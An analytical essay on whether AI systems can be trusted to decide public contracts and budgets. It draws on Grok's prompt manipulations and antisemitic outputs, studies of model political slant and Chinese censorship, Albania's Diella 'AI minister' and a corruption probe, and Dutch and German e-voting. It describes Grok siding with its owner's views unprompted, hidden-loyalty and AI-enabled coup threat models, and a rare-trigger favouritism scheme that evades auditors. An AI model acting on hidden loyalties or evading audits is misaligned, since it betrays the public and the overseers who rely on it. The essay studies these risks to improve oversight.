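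xAI's statement, which IT-Online reproduces, said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt on 14 May, directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* notes that this explanation came nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* adds that xAI did not name anyone or give the exact wording, and considers it unclear whether the cause was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment.

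On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because the temporary prompt reportedly included a general instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. If so, a prompt written to change answers about one country also changed answers about an unrelated subject.

In July, after xAI had begun publishing its prompts, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update late on 7 July restored discarded instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others were instructions to reflect the tone of a user's post and keep the reply engaging.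 In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to reinforce hateful views already in a thread when it should have refused. The company removed the old code and published the new prompt.

Willison then noticed that the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. He had studied those prompts and suspected two other lines, one of which asked Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. If xAI's account is correct, a capable outsider who had read all the published prompts suspected the wrong lines because the company hadn't published the ones responsible. The council would face the same risk if it relied on a prompt that the developer chose to show it.

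That same month, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions, such as one about Israel and Gaza. xAI listed this among the issues it had found. It explained that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was an xAI product, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead. A system might therefore favour its developer without being told to, for example in a tender where a sister company of the developer is bidding.

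xAI's explanations include an overstepping employee, an unauthorised change, a faulty update and an inference by the model itself, but no decision by the company to mislead anyone. Outsiders have no good way to verify them. The changes of February and May matched Musk's interests or opinions, which is grounds for suspicion, whereas the July failure mainly embarrassed him. But even if every explanation is true, the February incident is worrying for the town, because a single employee changed what Grok told everyone who asked. Residents would have to trust the developer's internal controls as well as its intentions.

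Musk announced some changes openly. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then named low fertility rates instead, one of his concerns (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that after the instruction about media bias, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

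The New York Times tested how far such changes had moved Grok's politics by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The prompts probably caused most of these differences, since the reporters recreated older versions by changing the prompts. The shift to the left suggests that Musk had less control over the answers than he wanted. A developer that used a general instruction to help one bidder might similarly distort other awards, which would give outsiders more to notice.

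### Whether models share their creators' politics

Few owners state their political preferences as openly as Musk, so researchers have looked for those preferences in the models. Buyl and colleagues asked 19 language models to describe 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supports. Because models answer direct political questions inconsistently, the researchers gave each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its description of Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, as neutral.

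American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models working in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to leaders of the Soviet Union, North Korea, Russia and China. The two groups differed in language as well as developer, and the same model also gave different ratings in different languages. Some of the gap may come from the texts that exist in each language rather than from anyone's decision.

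Comparing American models in English removes that problem. Google's Gemini was more favourable than Grok to figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, and less favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. That fits the two companies' reputations, but the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also resembled Grok, even though Musk has long criticised ChatGPT as "woke". The study used a version of Grok from before the 2025 changes.

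Commercial aims may explain some differences between models better than political beliefs do. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was more supportive of China and Russia, while Alibaba's was more supportive of the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the domestic market and that Alibaba wanted to compete abroad.

The title of Buyl and colleagues' study goes further than the evidence supports. They did not measure what the creators believe, and they say they did not try to identify what caused the differences between models. The ratings also combine how a model describes people with how it interprets its own descriptions. The differences still seem real. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

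Buyl and colleagues refuse to call any of the models biased, because that would require a neutral position to measure them against, and they doubt that one exists. They also warn that governments could abuse a legal requirement of neutrality for political ends, and recommend that buyers consider a model's ideology alongside its cost and accuracy. Their doubt is a problem for the councillor, whose argument assumes that the machine is neutral. How a model rates Snowden should hardly affect a decision about a road contract, but a general tendency to favour equality over growth could affect how it divides a budget between a school and a road.

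### Political restrictions in Chinese models

Chinese models offer clearer evidence of deliberate choices by developers, because the law requires those choices. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 rules on online content that require companies to filter content and penalise those that don't. Developers comply by training the model and by filtering requests and answers on their servers. Researchers distinguish "hard" censorship, in which the model refuses to discuss a subject such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, from "soft" censorship, in which it answers evasively. This mainly benefits the government, not the developer, so residents who ask only what the developer gains could overlook other parties' interests.

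Users can easily notice when a model refuses to answer, but they have no reason to look further when a fluent answer leaves out one fact. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's model R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, and 20 harmless ones for comparison. Some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The researchers also looked for omissions in the answers R1 did give.

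Restrictions can also spread from one model to another. DeepSeek did not place R1's restrictions only on its own servers, so people who run R1 on their own computers do not escape them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research showing that these restrictions persist across languages and carry over to models distilled from R1, meaning models that learned from its answers. A local company could therefore sell the town a system with restrictions that the company had neither chosen nor noticed.

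Different models from one developer can behave very differently. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored 13.4% of them. Some drop was likely because the prompts were chosen for R1's reactions, but such a large one suggests that the restrictions grew between the two models. Tests that the council ran on one version would therefore be a poor guide to how the next version would behave.

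### Hidden loyalties and AI-enabled coups

A hidden loyalty is a disposition, undisclosed to users, to favour some party. It could serve much larger ambitions than a road contract. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. People who want to take power have always needed help from others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay, and clerks can warn the press. If AI systems could do all this work, anyone who controlled the systems would no longer need these people's consent.

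Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or the head of a company could replace staff with systems openly loyal to him. A small group could have sole access to systems far more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan and carry out a takeover. Or someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that many institutions then adopt, possibly including the armed forces. Each institution would believe the systems served it until that person used them for something else. If AI systems also did much of the work of building their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

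The risk depends heavily on whether AI could replace the people whose refusal now stops a coup, including those who would have to carry out its orders in the streets. The argument about sole access also depends on rival developers and governments being too far behind to resist. A hidden loyalty would have to go undetected in tests by people who might be looking for it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to make systems refuse to help with coups, outsiders to audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and more than one group to have access to the most capable ones.

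Nothing in Grok's history comes close to this kind of secret loyalty. Users noticed its replies about South Africa within hours because Grok gave them to people who had asked about baseball. But users would see few signs in ordinary use of a loyalty that affected behaviour only on rare, important occasions. R1's restrictions spread to models distilled from it, which is some evidence that one model can pass a disposition to another, though refusing to discuss known topics is much simpler than secretly serving someone.

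People who think a coup is far-fetched can still accept part of the argument, because officials who refuse orders also protect a town. A procurement officer whose boss orders her to raise bid B's quality score can say no, ask for the order in writing or call a newspaper. If the system scores the bids, only people at the developer who know about the change could object in these ways, and they may live in another country and have no interest in the hill's road.

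### What restrains developers

Competition gives developers a reason not to favour themselves. Customers who suspect favouritism can switch to another developer, and comparing several companies' systems may expose one that reaches unusual decisions. Buyl and colleagues suggest that regulators try to prevent monopolies, though they want to preserve the variety of political views among models. But a council that has reorganised its finance office around one system will find it expensive to switch, and systems distilled from the same model may all share its slant, which a comparison among them would not reveal.

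Competitors can also depend on each other. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity from SpaceX, whose products now include Grok, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison quotes. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. A company that depends on a competitor in this way might hesitate to publicise its misconduct, although there is no sign that Anthropic has held back.

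A developer can lose business over a scandal, and fear of that can make it act quickly. In July 2026, users found that xAI's coding tool could upload whole folders from their computers, in one case including passwords and private photos. Willison reports that within about a day of the backlash, xAI had switched the feature off, promised to delete the data and published the tool's code. xAI said it had respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. A year earlier, according to 404 Media, xAI's planned partnership with the US government collapsed after the "MechaHitler" posts.

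In both cases, though, people could see what had happened, because uploading a folder leaves a record and an antisemitic post is public. They couldn't tell from a bid's quality score of 93 whether the developer had skewed it. A bad reputation with one group can also attract another. Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so some customers presumably wanted the slant that others objected to.

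Staff may refuse to take part in a manipulation or tell the press about it. This safeguard works best when many people have to know about the manipulation, as they probably would if a company collected slanted data and trained a model on it over several months. Changing the system prompt requires far fewer people. According to xAI, one employee made the February change without consulting anyone, and users discovered it. If developers hand more of their work to AI systems, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect, fewer employees will be able to object or leak.

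Governments can act against a developer, as some did in Grok's case. After the July posts, a complaint about offensive remarks on Polish politicians went to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. But the law can also serve whoever holds power. The Turkish block protected a president from criticism, and Chinese law requires developers to slant their models.

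Courts in a country with fair laws would still need proof. The firm behind bid A could sue over the road contract, and its lawyers might show that the developer owned shares in the winning firm. The developer would reply that equal weights are common and that the council wanted a durable road. The court would have no good basis for deciding between them unless it could find out when the developer chose the weights and what it knew about the bids then.

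## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

Prosecutors in Albania have accused two officials of rigging public contracts while they ran the agency that built an AI system meant to prevent corruption in such contracts. Prime Minister Edi Rama had presented the system, Diella, as a minister that nobody could bribe. The accusations are not convictions, and no known report alleges that anyone tampered with Diella itself. But Rama had made much the same argument as the councillor, and the investigation is grounds for her opponent's objection about who builds the machine.

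### From online assistant to minister

In January 2025, the government launched Diella (Albanian for "sun") as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. It helped people obtain official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital infrastructure, developed Diella with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama, according to Nicole Anliker of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. AKSHI also manages Diella, so one agency is both developer and deployer, whereas the town's residents could suspect the supplier and the finance office separately.

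The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former British prime minister's organisation, may also have worked on the project. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that the institute has presented "Diella 2.0" as part of its own work. An Albanian who wanted to judge the system by its makers would have to consider the agency, Microsoft and possibly the institute.

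On 11 September 2025, Rama announced that Diella would oversee all public procurement (the state's purchases of goods, services and building work) and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, says the system would assess each bid independently and objectively. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and has to reduce corruption to do so. At the time, the mayor of Tirana, a close ally of Rama, was in jail on corruption charges, and a former deputy prime minister had fled the country.

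Rama later told the New York Times that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and is not afraid of reprisals, whereas completely fair dealings are difficult in "a country of cousins" (quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026)). This is close to the councillor's premise that a machine has no side, but Rama was describing officials who are too close to the bidders, not strangers who distrust each other. Albania seems to have both problems, since it came last in the ranking of 90 economies by interpersonal trust.

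Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice were used for Diella, is suing for €1 million. She says her contract covered the e-Albania assistant, not a minister. According to Ta Nea, a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead. The government denies misusing Bisha's likeness.

### Who is legally responsible

Albanian ministers must be mentally competent citizens over 18, and Diella is not a citizen. President Bajram Begaj's decrees avoided this problem by giving the responsibility to Rama. The decree of 12 September 2025 appointing him prime minister also put him in charge of setting up and running the "virtual minister", and the decree of 15 September appointing the cabinet repeated this.

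When Rama presented Diella, opposition members of parliament protested by banging their fists and shouting until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Rama showed parliament a video in which the avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*). In another video, the avatar said it had no ambitions or personal interests. Whoever controls the avatar also controls what it says, so such statements can't reassure anyone who distrusts the government.

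Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of both decrees, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties that appear in neither the constitution nor any law. The court dismissed the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, as 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports. It held that the decrees gave instructions to one person and set no general rules, so it could not review them in the abstract. It also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. The court therefore did not decide whether a government may have an AI minister.

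The court's reasoning nonetheless makes Diella a minister in little more than name. The court described Diella as a platform without legal personality that helps officials process data, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. In the court's view, using a technological tool cannot create or transfer public powers. The official who holds a power by law remains responsible for what the tool does, and the law must guarantee human oversight. Lajmi's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes a further consequence, that the rules on who may be a minister and which other positions a minister may hold do not apply to a computer program.

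Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. Rama had made a similar point at the United Nations on 25 September, two weeks before the ruling, when he said that no machine has democratic legitimacy and that every public decision must have a named person who can be called to answer for it (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

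This position protects people who want to challenge a decision, since they can hold an official to account. But it weakens the original promise. An official who answers for a contract must be free to reject the machine's assessment, or he would be blamed for a decision he could not change. If he has that freedom, bidders can still try to bribe him, and he may still favor his relatives.

### What Diella has decided

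There is no public evidence that Diella has ever awarded a contract or rejected a bid. In January 2026, Lara Jakes reported in the New York Times article *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* that in practice Diella helped people apply for government services online, and that it would "soon" be able to summarise tender applications and assess which bidder was best qualified. In August, IntelliNews still said Diella would eventually help evaluate tenders, and noted that the government had not fully explained how.

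By November, the government was using version 4.0, which lets people ask for a document in ordinary language. According to a video of the avatar, reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella had handled over 3 million interactions and helped to issue more than 160,000 documents since its launch. The video's only mention of procurement was that Diella had the task of contributing to reform. That same month, more than a year after the announcement, Rama told a forum in Paris that the government was aiming for procurement run entirely by AI, according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

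Jakes writes that the online service ended petty bribes for obtaining documents and booking appointments. If so, it worked by removing the clerk who could ask for money. The system did not have to judge who deserved what, as it would have to when choosing between bids.

Jakes quotes a December 2025 analysis by experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that the AI minister had improved the "efficiency and impartiality" of the government's procurement decisions. That assessment is hard to reconcile with Diella's record. Jakes reports that a month later it could not yet summarise a tender application, and she considers it impossible to measure how much corruption it has prevented.

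If the government introduces the summaries, Diella will only inform or advise officials, though busy ones may simply follow its advice. Outsiders would find its influence hard to judge. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, although the government says Diella's decisions will be auditable.

### The investigation of AKSHI

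On 16 December 2025, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime (SPAK) carried out an operation against an alleged criminal network at AKSHI. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. The operation also targeted a senior Tirana police officer and five businessmen, two of whom, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, avoided arrest at first (Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), which spells Beqiri's name "Beqiraj").

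SPAK accuses Karçanaj and Delibashi of violating equal treatment in tenders and of taking part in a structured criminal group. The accusations against Agasi and Beqiri, the group's alleged leaders, are more serious and include money laundering, unlawful deprivation of liberty and the use of violence against competitors.

*How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* (2026), a post on The Albanian Mechanism, a blog highly critical of Rama, quotes the prosecutors' file at length. According to the file, the group decided in advance which company would win. AKSHI wrote criteria that excluded other firms, found reasons to disqualify those that bid anyway, and set budgets far above market prices. It also classified some contracts as secret, so that firms without security clearance dropped out. The favoured company then allegedly passed on the surplus by paying false invoices, some for cookies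 and chocolate.

Prosecutors also suspect that kidnappers seized the owner of a technology company and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his complaints about AKSHI tenders. The blog mentions a list of seven tenders. IntelliNews puts the number at more than a dozen in its summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists.

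SPAK has seized assets worth about €40 million, which belonged to five people (Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*), so the figure is not an estimate of what Karçanaj received. Prosecutors took property in Tirana and Qerret, an olive grove, a car and several bank accounts from her. They allege that she received €200,000 from one man and, on several occasions, wine boxes filled with banknotes (Alfapress' *Wine boxes filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes*).

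Reports also disagree about how far the case has gone. In January 2026, Jakes wrote that prosecutors had not formally charged either official, while Anliker refers to an indictment. The later and more specific account is IntelliNews's, from August. It says that prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had indicted none of them. Police arrested Agasi at the end of that month. By October, Karçanaj, now the agency's former director, had to report to the prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*

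The coverage quotes no reply from Karçanaj or Delibashi to the accusations. Karçanaj, Beqiri and others have asked the High Court to release their seized assets (Ora News' *GRUPI AKSHI” KËRKON PRONAT!*). Rama told Jakes that people should "wait and see". Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, pointed out to her that the government had not interfered in the investigation.

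According to IntelliNews, Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case is connected to Diella because the accused ran the agency that controlled it. They may have had the opportunity to alter Diella, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

### Rigging a tender around an honest machine

Suppose that Diella had already been scoring AKSHI's bids, and scoring them fairly. Most of the alleged scheme could still have worked.

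| Alleged step | What fair scoring would have changed |
|---|---|
| Writing criteria that exclude some firms | Nothing, if the system applies the criteria as written |
| Classifying a contract so that bidders need clearance | Nothing, since firms without clearance are out before the scoring |
| Setting an inflated budget | Little, unless the system can compare prices with the market |
| Finding reasons to disqualify rivals | Possibly a lot, if the system checks every bid by the same rules |
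| Threatening a rival until he withdraws his complaints | Nothing |

In the road contract example, the developer had to adjust a weight or a score, but officials can rig a tender without touching the software by writing criteria that suit a favoured firm. A fair system would then pick that firm because it really would meet the criteria best, and the government could cite the system's impartiality as proof that the tender was clean. Rama's argument that technology has no friends would be true, but it would not protect the losing bidders from criteria written to suit a competitor.

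The government could also let AI write the criteria and set the budgets, as Rama's remark in Paris might imply. That would take these steps away from procurement officials, but it would also give far more power to the people who configure the system, who in Albania work for the agency under investigation. Jakes reports that the accusations have led people to ask whether someone could give an AI minister inaccurate data or program it to ignore certain evidence of corruption.

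Human investigators uncovered the alleged scheme. According to The Albanian Mechanism, SPAK's file grew out of separate cases that included smuggling, drug trafficking and a kidnapping, and its evidence includes videos that Agasi had recorded in his own office. A system that reads bids would not have had access to any of this information.

### Albanian opinion

Coverage of Diella cites no poll on whether Albanians trust it. Tirana Times quotes two Facebook comments from September 2025, before the arrests. One person wrote, "Even Diella will be corrupted in Albania," which fits the spillover hypothesis. Another expected the stealing to continue while "the blame will go to Diella", much as Ryan feared that companies would blame their machines. Two comments are very weak evidence of public opinion, especially since people who are content with a new government service seldom write about it.

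The case is therefore weak evidence about whether distrustful people accept a machine. Albanians never chose Diella. Rama announced it after winning the 2025 election, in which he had campaigned on joining the European Union, and its role was established by decree. He expected distrust of officials to make an AI minister attractive, but he also had reason to impress the European Union. To test his expectation, researchers would have had to ask Albanians before and after December 2025 whether they would rather have Diella or an official award a contract, and whether they trusted AKSHI.

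One case also can't establish how often the builders of such systems are corrupt, or whether a machine with real authority over tenders would reduce corruption, since Diella has had no such authority. The case does illustrate the opponent's fourth premise, that someone builds the machine and can alter it. That premise will hold even if the courts acquit Karçanaj and Delibashi, because a bidder who loses a contract will still have to rely on a system controlled by an agency that reports to the prime minister.

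## What would let outsiders check a system they do not trust

An agency's own account of how its AI system works will not reassure a bidder who suspects the agency. She needs evidence that would look different if the agency had cheated. Voters in the Netherlands and Germany needed the same kind of evidence when their governments let machines record and count votes, and in both countries the machines lost their legal basis. Residents would have a harder time checking an AI system that divides their town's budget, because people agree much less about how to divide a budget than about how to count votes.

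### The Dutch voting machines

The Netherlands used electronic voting machines for years with little controversy. Jacobs and Pieters (2009), in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, write that the government promoted them from 1994, and that people mainly worried about whether elderly voters could use them. (Both took part in later events. Jacobs sat on an official commission, and Pieters worked on electronic voting at the interior ministry.)

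The most common model, made by Nedap, kept votes only in electronic memory. Officials could compare the votes for each candidate with the votes for each party and the overall total, but all of these numbers came from the machine. If it had recorded some votes for the wrong party, the totals would still have matched.

A 1997 regulation set detailed requirements for the voting machines, including a failure rate of one in a million for stored votes. It did not mention recounts, and most of its rules on reliability and security concerned faults under normal conditions, not fraud. Only one institute, TNO, tested the machines. It alone received the source code, the program as programmers write and read it, and its reports were secret. Citizens who requested the code under freedom of information law did not get it, because it was the manufacturer's intellectual property.

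In 2006, Rop Gonggrijp founded a pressure group called "We don't trust voting computers". The group obtained some Nedap voting machines, took them apart and worked out how their program operated. On 4 October, seven weeks before a general election, it replaced the program on live television by swapping two memory chips, which could make a machine miscount votes or play chess. EDRi's *European e-voting machines cracked by Dutch group* (2006) reports that the swap took less than five minutes and that 90% of Dutch votes were cast on such computers. The demonstration showed that someone could rig an election, but it did not show that anyone had done so.

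The group also showed that an eavesdropper could pick up radio signals from a machine's display, which threatened the secrecy of the vote. The intelligence service then found that touch-screen machines from another manufacturer, Sdu, leaked much more. According to NDI's *Netherlands*, the minister withdrew approval for 1,200 Sdu machines on 30 October, and Amsterdam went back to pencil and paper. He let most Nedap machines stay in use once they had seals and non-reprogrammable chips, although someone who got past the seals could presumably still have swapped the chips.

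Two commissions then examined the affair. One concluded in April 2007 that the government had too little expertise and depended too much on outside parties, and it questioned TNO's role as both designer and tester of the machines. In September, the other recommended machines that print each voter's choice on paper for the voter to read before putting it in a ballot box. EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* (2007) reports that a court withdrew approval for all Nedap machines on 1 October. The printers proved impractical because a prototype with enough shielding against eavesdropping weighed almost 100 kg. By the summer of 2008, the country had returned to paper ballots counted by hand.

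Jacobs and Pieters explain the sudden reversal with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People have confidence in something when they don't consider alternatives to it, and they trust it when they have weighed its risks against those of other options. The Dutch had confidence in the machines until the activists presented paper as a safer alternative, and the machines compared badly. Residents would compare the town's AI system with the council from the start, because the council already writes the budget.

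### The German ruling

About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 parliamentary election. The interior ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing company secrets, and two people challenged the use of the machines. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) found their use unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge.

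The court pointed out that falsifying a paper election takes considerable effort and will probably be detected, whereas one altered program can affect every vote on a machine, or on many machines. It did not accept an on-screen confirmation of the vote as enough, because the voter could not see what the machine had stored. It also rejected a printed total as insufficient, because the total showed only that the machine had processed as many votes as there had been voters.

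The court then found that most other safeguards could not replace checking by citizens. These included official tests of a sample machine and laws that provided for secure storage and punished election fraud. The court thought that even publishing the source code would not have helped much, because only specialists can judge code and test reports, and the tests take place long before the election. A paper record that each voter can check, and that officials or citizens can recount, would be enough, because citizens could then check the result without understanding the machine.

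The court allows exceptions that serve other constitutional aims. Postal voting is one, because it lets more people take part, even though nobody can watch voters fill in their ballots at home. Getting the results sooner did not justify an exception. Although the court found the machines unconstitutional, it let the 2005 result stand because nothing suggested that they had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated them.

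The court argued that public checks make it possible to refute unjustified suspicion as well as to expose manipulation, which should appeal to honest developers. If the town's developer treated both camps fairly but could not prove it, the camp that got less money could accuse it of favouritism as easily as if it had cheated.

The ruling applies to elections, which the court treated as special because citizens use them to hand power to parliament. It does not require a town to make its budget or contracts equally easy to check. The councillor's opponent could argue that giving a machine final authority also hands over power, but a court might reply that the elected council can take that power back.

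### Why a large AI model cannot meet this standard

A vote count has one correct result, and anyone who can count can work it out from the ballots. A large language model produces its answers using billions of numbers that the developer adjusted through training. A resident who looked through those numbers would find nothing about roads or schools, and even experts can't simply read off why the hill received 40% of the money.

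Outsiders could not check the town's budget by running the model again, because a second run would only show that the system gives the same answer twice. The German court made a similar objection to voting machines, that a recount inside the machine only repeats what the machine has stored. Paper ballots are a useful check because they record what voters wanted independently of the machine, but the town has no independent record of the right budget.

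The town could still make parts of a decision easy to check. After awarding the road contract, it could publish the bids, their scores, and the percentages for price and quality that the council had fixed beforehand. Anyone could then check the arithmetic, but not whether the quality scores were honest. For that, residents would have to depend on someone else's skill or honesty, and who that is would depend on the check they used.

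### Published rules and instructions

A developer can publish the principles it trains a model to follow and the system prompt it runs the model with. Residents can then see what the developer says it wants, and critics can hold it to that. If the prompt favours local firms, a firm from elsewhere can object before it bids. But a published prompt doesn't show what the model learned in training, and it may be incomplete. The prompt xAI published for Grok left out the lines that xAI later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Residents still have to trust the developer to publish everything and to run what it has published.

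Cryptography could remove some of the need for that trust. Jacobs and Pieters describe RIES, an online voting system that 120,000 people used in Dutch water board elections in 2004. It relied on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. It is practically impossible to reconstruct a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. Before the election, the organisers published hashes of every possible vote, each linked to a candidate. Afterwards they published the votes they had received, so that each voter could look up her own and anyone could recount them all. Radboud University recounted the votes and confirmed the official figures.

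The town's developer could similarly publish a hash of the model, the prompt and the scoring rules before any bids arrived. If the firm behind bid A sued, the developer would give the files to a court-appointed expert, who would recompute the hash and rerun the award. A matching hash would show that nobody had changed the files after seeing the bids, though the files could still have been unfair from the start.

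The expert would have to compute the hash herself. Nedap's machines in Germany could display checksums, which serve a similar purpose, but the machines' own software calculated them, so a rigged program could have displayed the expected numbers.

RIES also shows that voters may still have to trust the organisers of a system designed for checking. The organisers generated a secret key for each voter and were supposed to destroy their copies. If they kept the keys, they could vote in other people's names, and no recount would reveal it. A security company later found further weaknesses, and the water boards cancelled online voting in 2008.

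### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's trained numbers, known as its weights. Anyone with powerful enough computers can then run the model and test it as often as they like, without the developer knowing what they are testing. The town could also keep its own copy, which the developer could not change. The Dutch activists succeeded because they had machines they could take apart. They could not have inspected a model that way if it ran only on its developer's servers.

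The German court's doubts about source code apply even more strongly to a model's weights, because programmers write code for other people to read. Publication can also be partial. After a Dutch online voting trial in 2004, the government published the code written specifically for the trial but not the supplier's general components, so outsiders could read some of the program but not run it. The developer of an open-weight model can likewise keep the training data secret, so that outsiders can run the model but can't find out what it learned from.

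Residents would still have to trust the finance office to use the published version, and trust whoever had tested it. Open weights would also let every firm, not just a favoured one, test drafts of its bid on the model. That is fairer, but the contract might then go to the firm that is best at tailoring its bid to the model.

### Independent audits

An auditor can examine a system for people who lack the time or skill to do it themselves, though how much she finds depends partly on her access. If she can only submit bids and read the scores, she can submit pairs of bids that differ only in the firm's name. A difference in the scores would be good evidence of favouritism. But a developer could make the system favour a firm only when its bid contains a rare feature, such as an unusual phrase the firm has agreed to use.

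Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 bids, each with the same small chance *p* of containing that feature. The probability that she finds the feature at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000.

| How often the feature occurs | Chance that 1,000 tests include it |
|---|---|
| 1 bid in 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 bid in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 bid in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 bid in 100,000 | 1% |

If a feature occurs once in 10,000 bids, the auditor would need to test about 30,000 bids to have a 95% chance of including it, and she would still have to notice that the score was too high. An auditor with access to the training data and the developer's internal messages could look for the cause instead. She might find a batch of training examples that all praise one firm, or an email asking for them. But unless the law or the contract guarantees this access, the developer decides what she sees. Her findings also apply only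 to the version she examined.

An auditor with good access can still miss problems if given the wrong instructions. TNO had the source code of the Dutch voting machines, which the activists had to reconstruct. But the official requirements for the machines included little about fraud and nothing about recounts, so a careful, honest tester could have approved a machine that a stranger could reprogram in five minutes. Similarly, if the town asked its auditor only whether the system was accurate and secure, she might never check who owned shares in the road builders.

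Technical proof can also make people overconfident. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that fallacies in how people use technical verification leave loopholes for dishonest developers, and that people then trust the process more than it deserves. They want verification to include non-technical methods. For example, a developer could truthfully announce that a cryptographic hash had proved its files unchanged, and many residents would probably think this meant the system had been proved fair.

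### Comparing several systems

The council could give the same bids to systems from several developers and compare the results. It could do this without permission to inspect the systems, and if one developer's system favoured a particular firm, its results might differ from the others'. Radboud University's recount of the online votes was a similar check, because the university calculated the result itself instead of relying on the organisers' calculation.

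If two counts of the same votes differ, somebody has made a mistake or cheated, but honest systems can easily disagree about bids, particularly when two are as close as A and B. One disagreement would therefore prove very little, but a pattern over many contracts could be informative. If the town's system had chosen the same firm for 12 of 20 contracts, and three other systems would each have chosen it for about five, the council would have good reason to demand an explanation.

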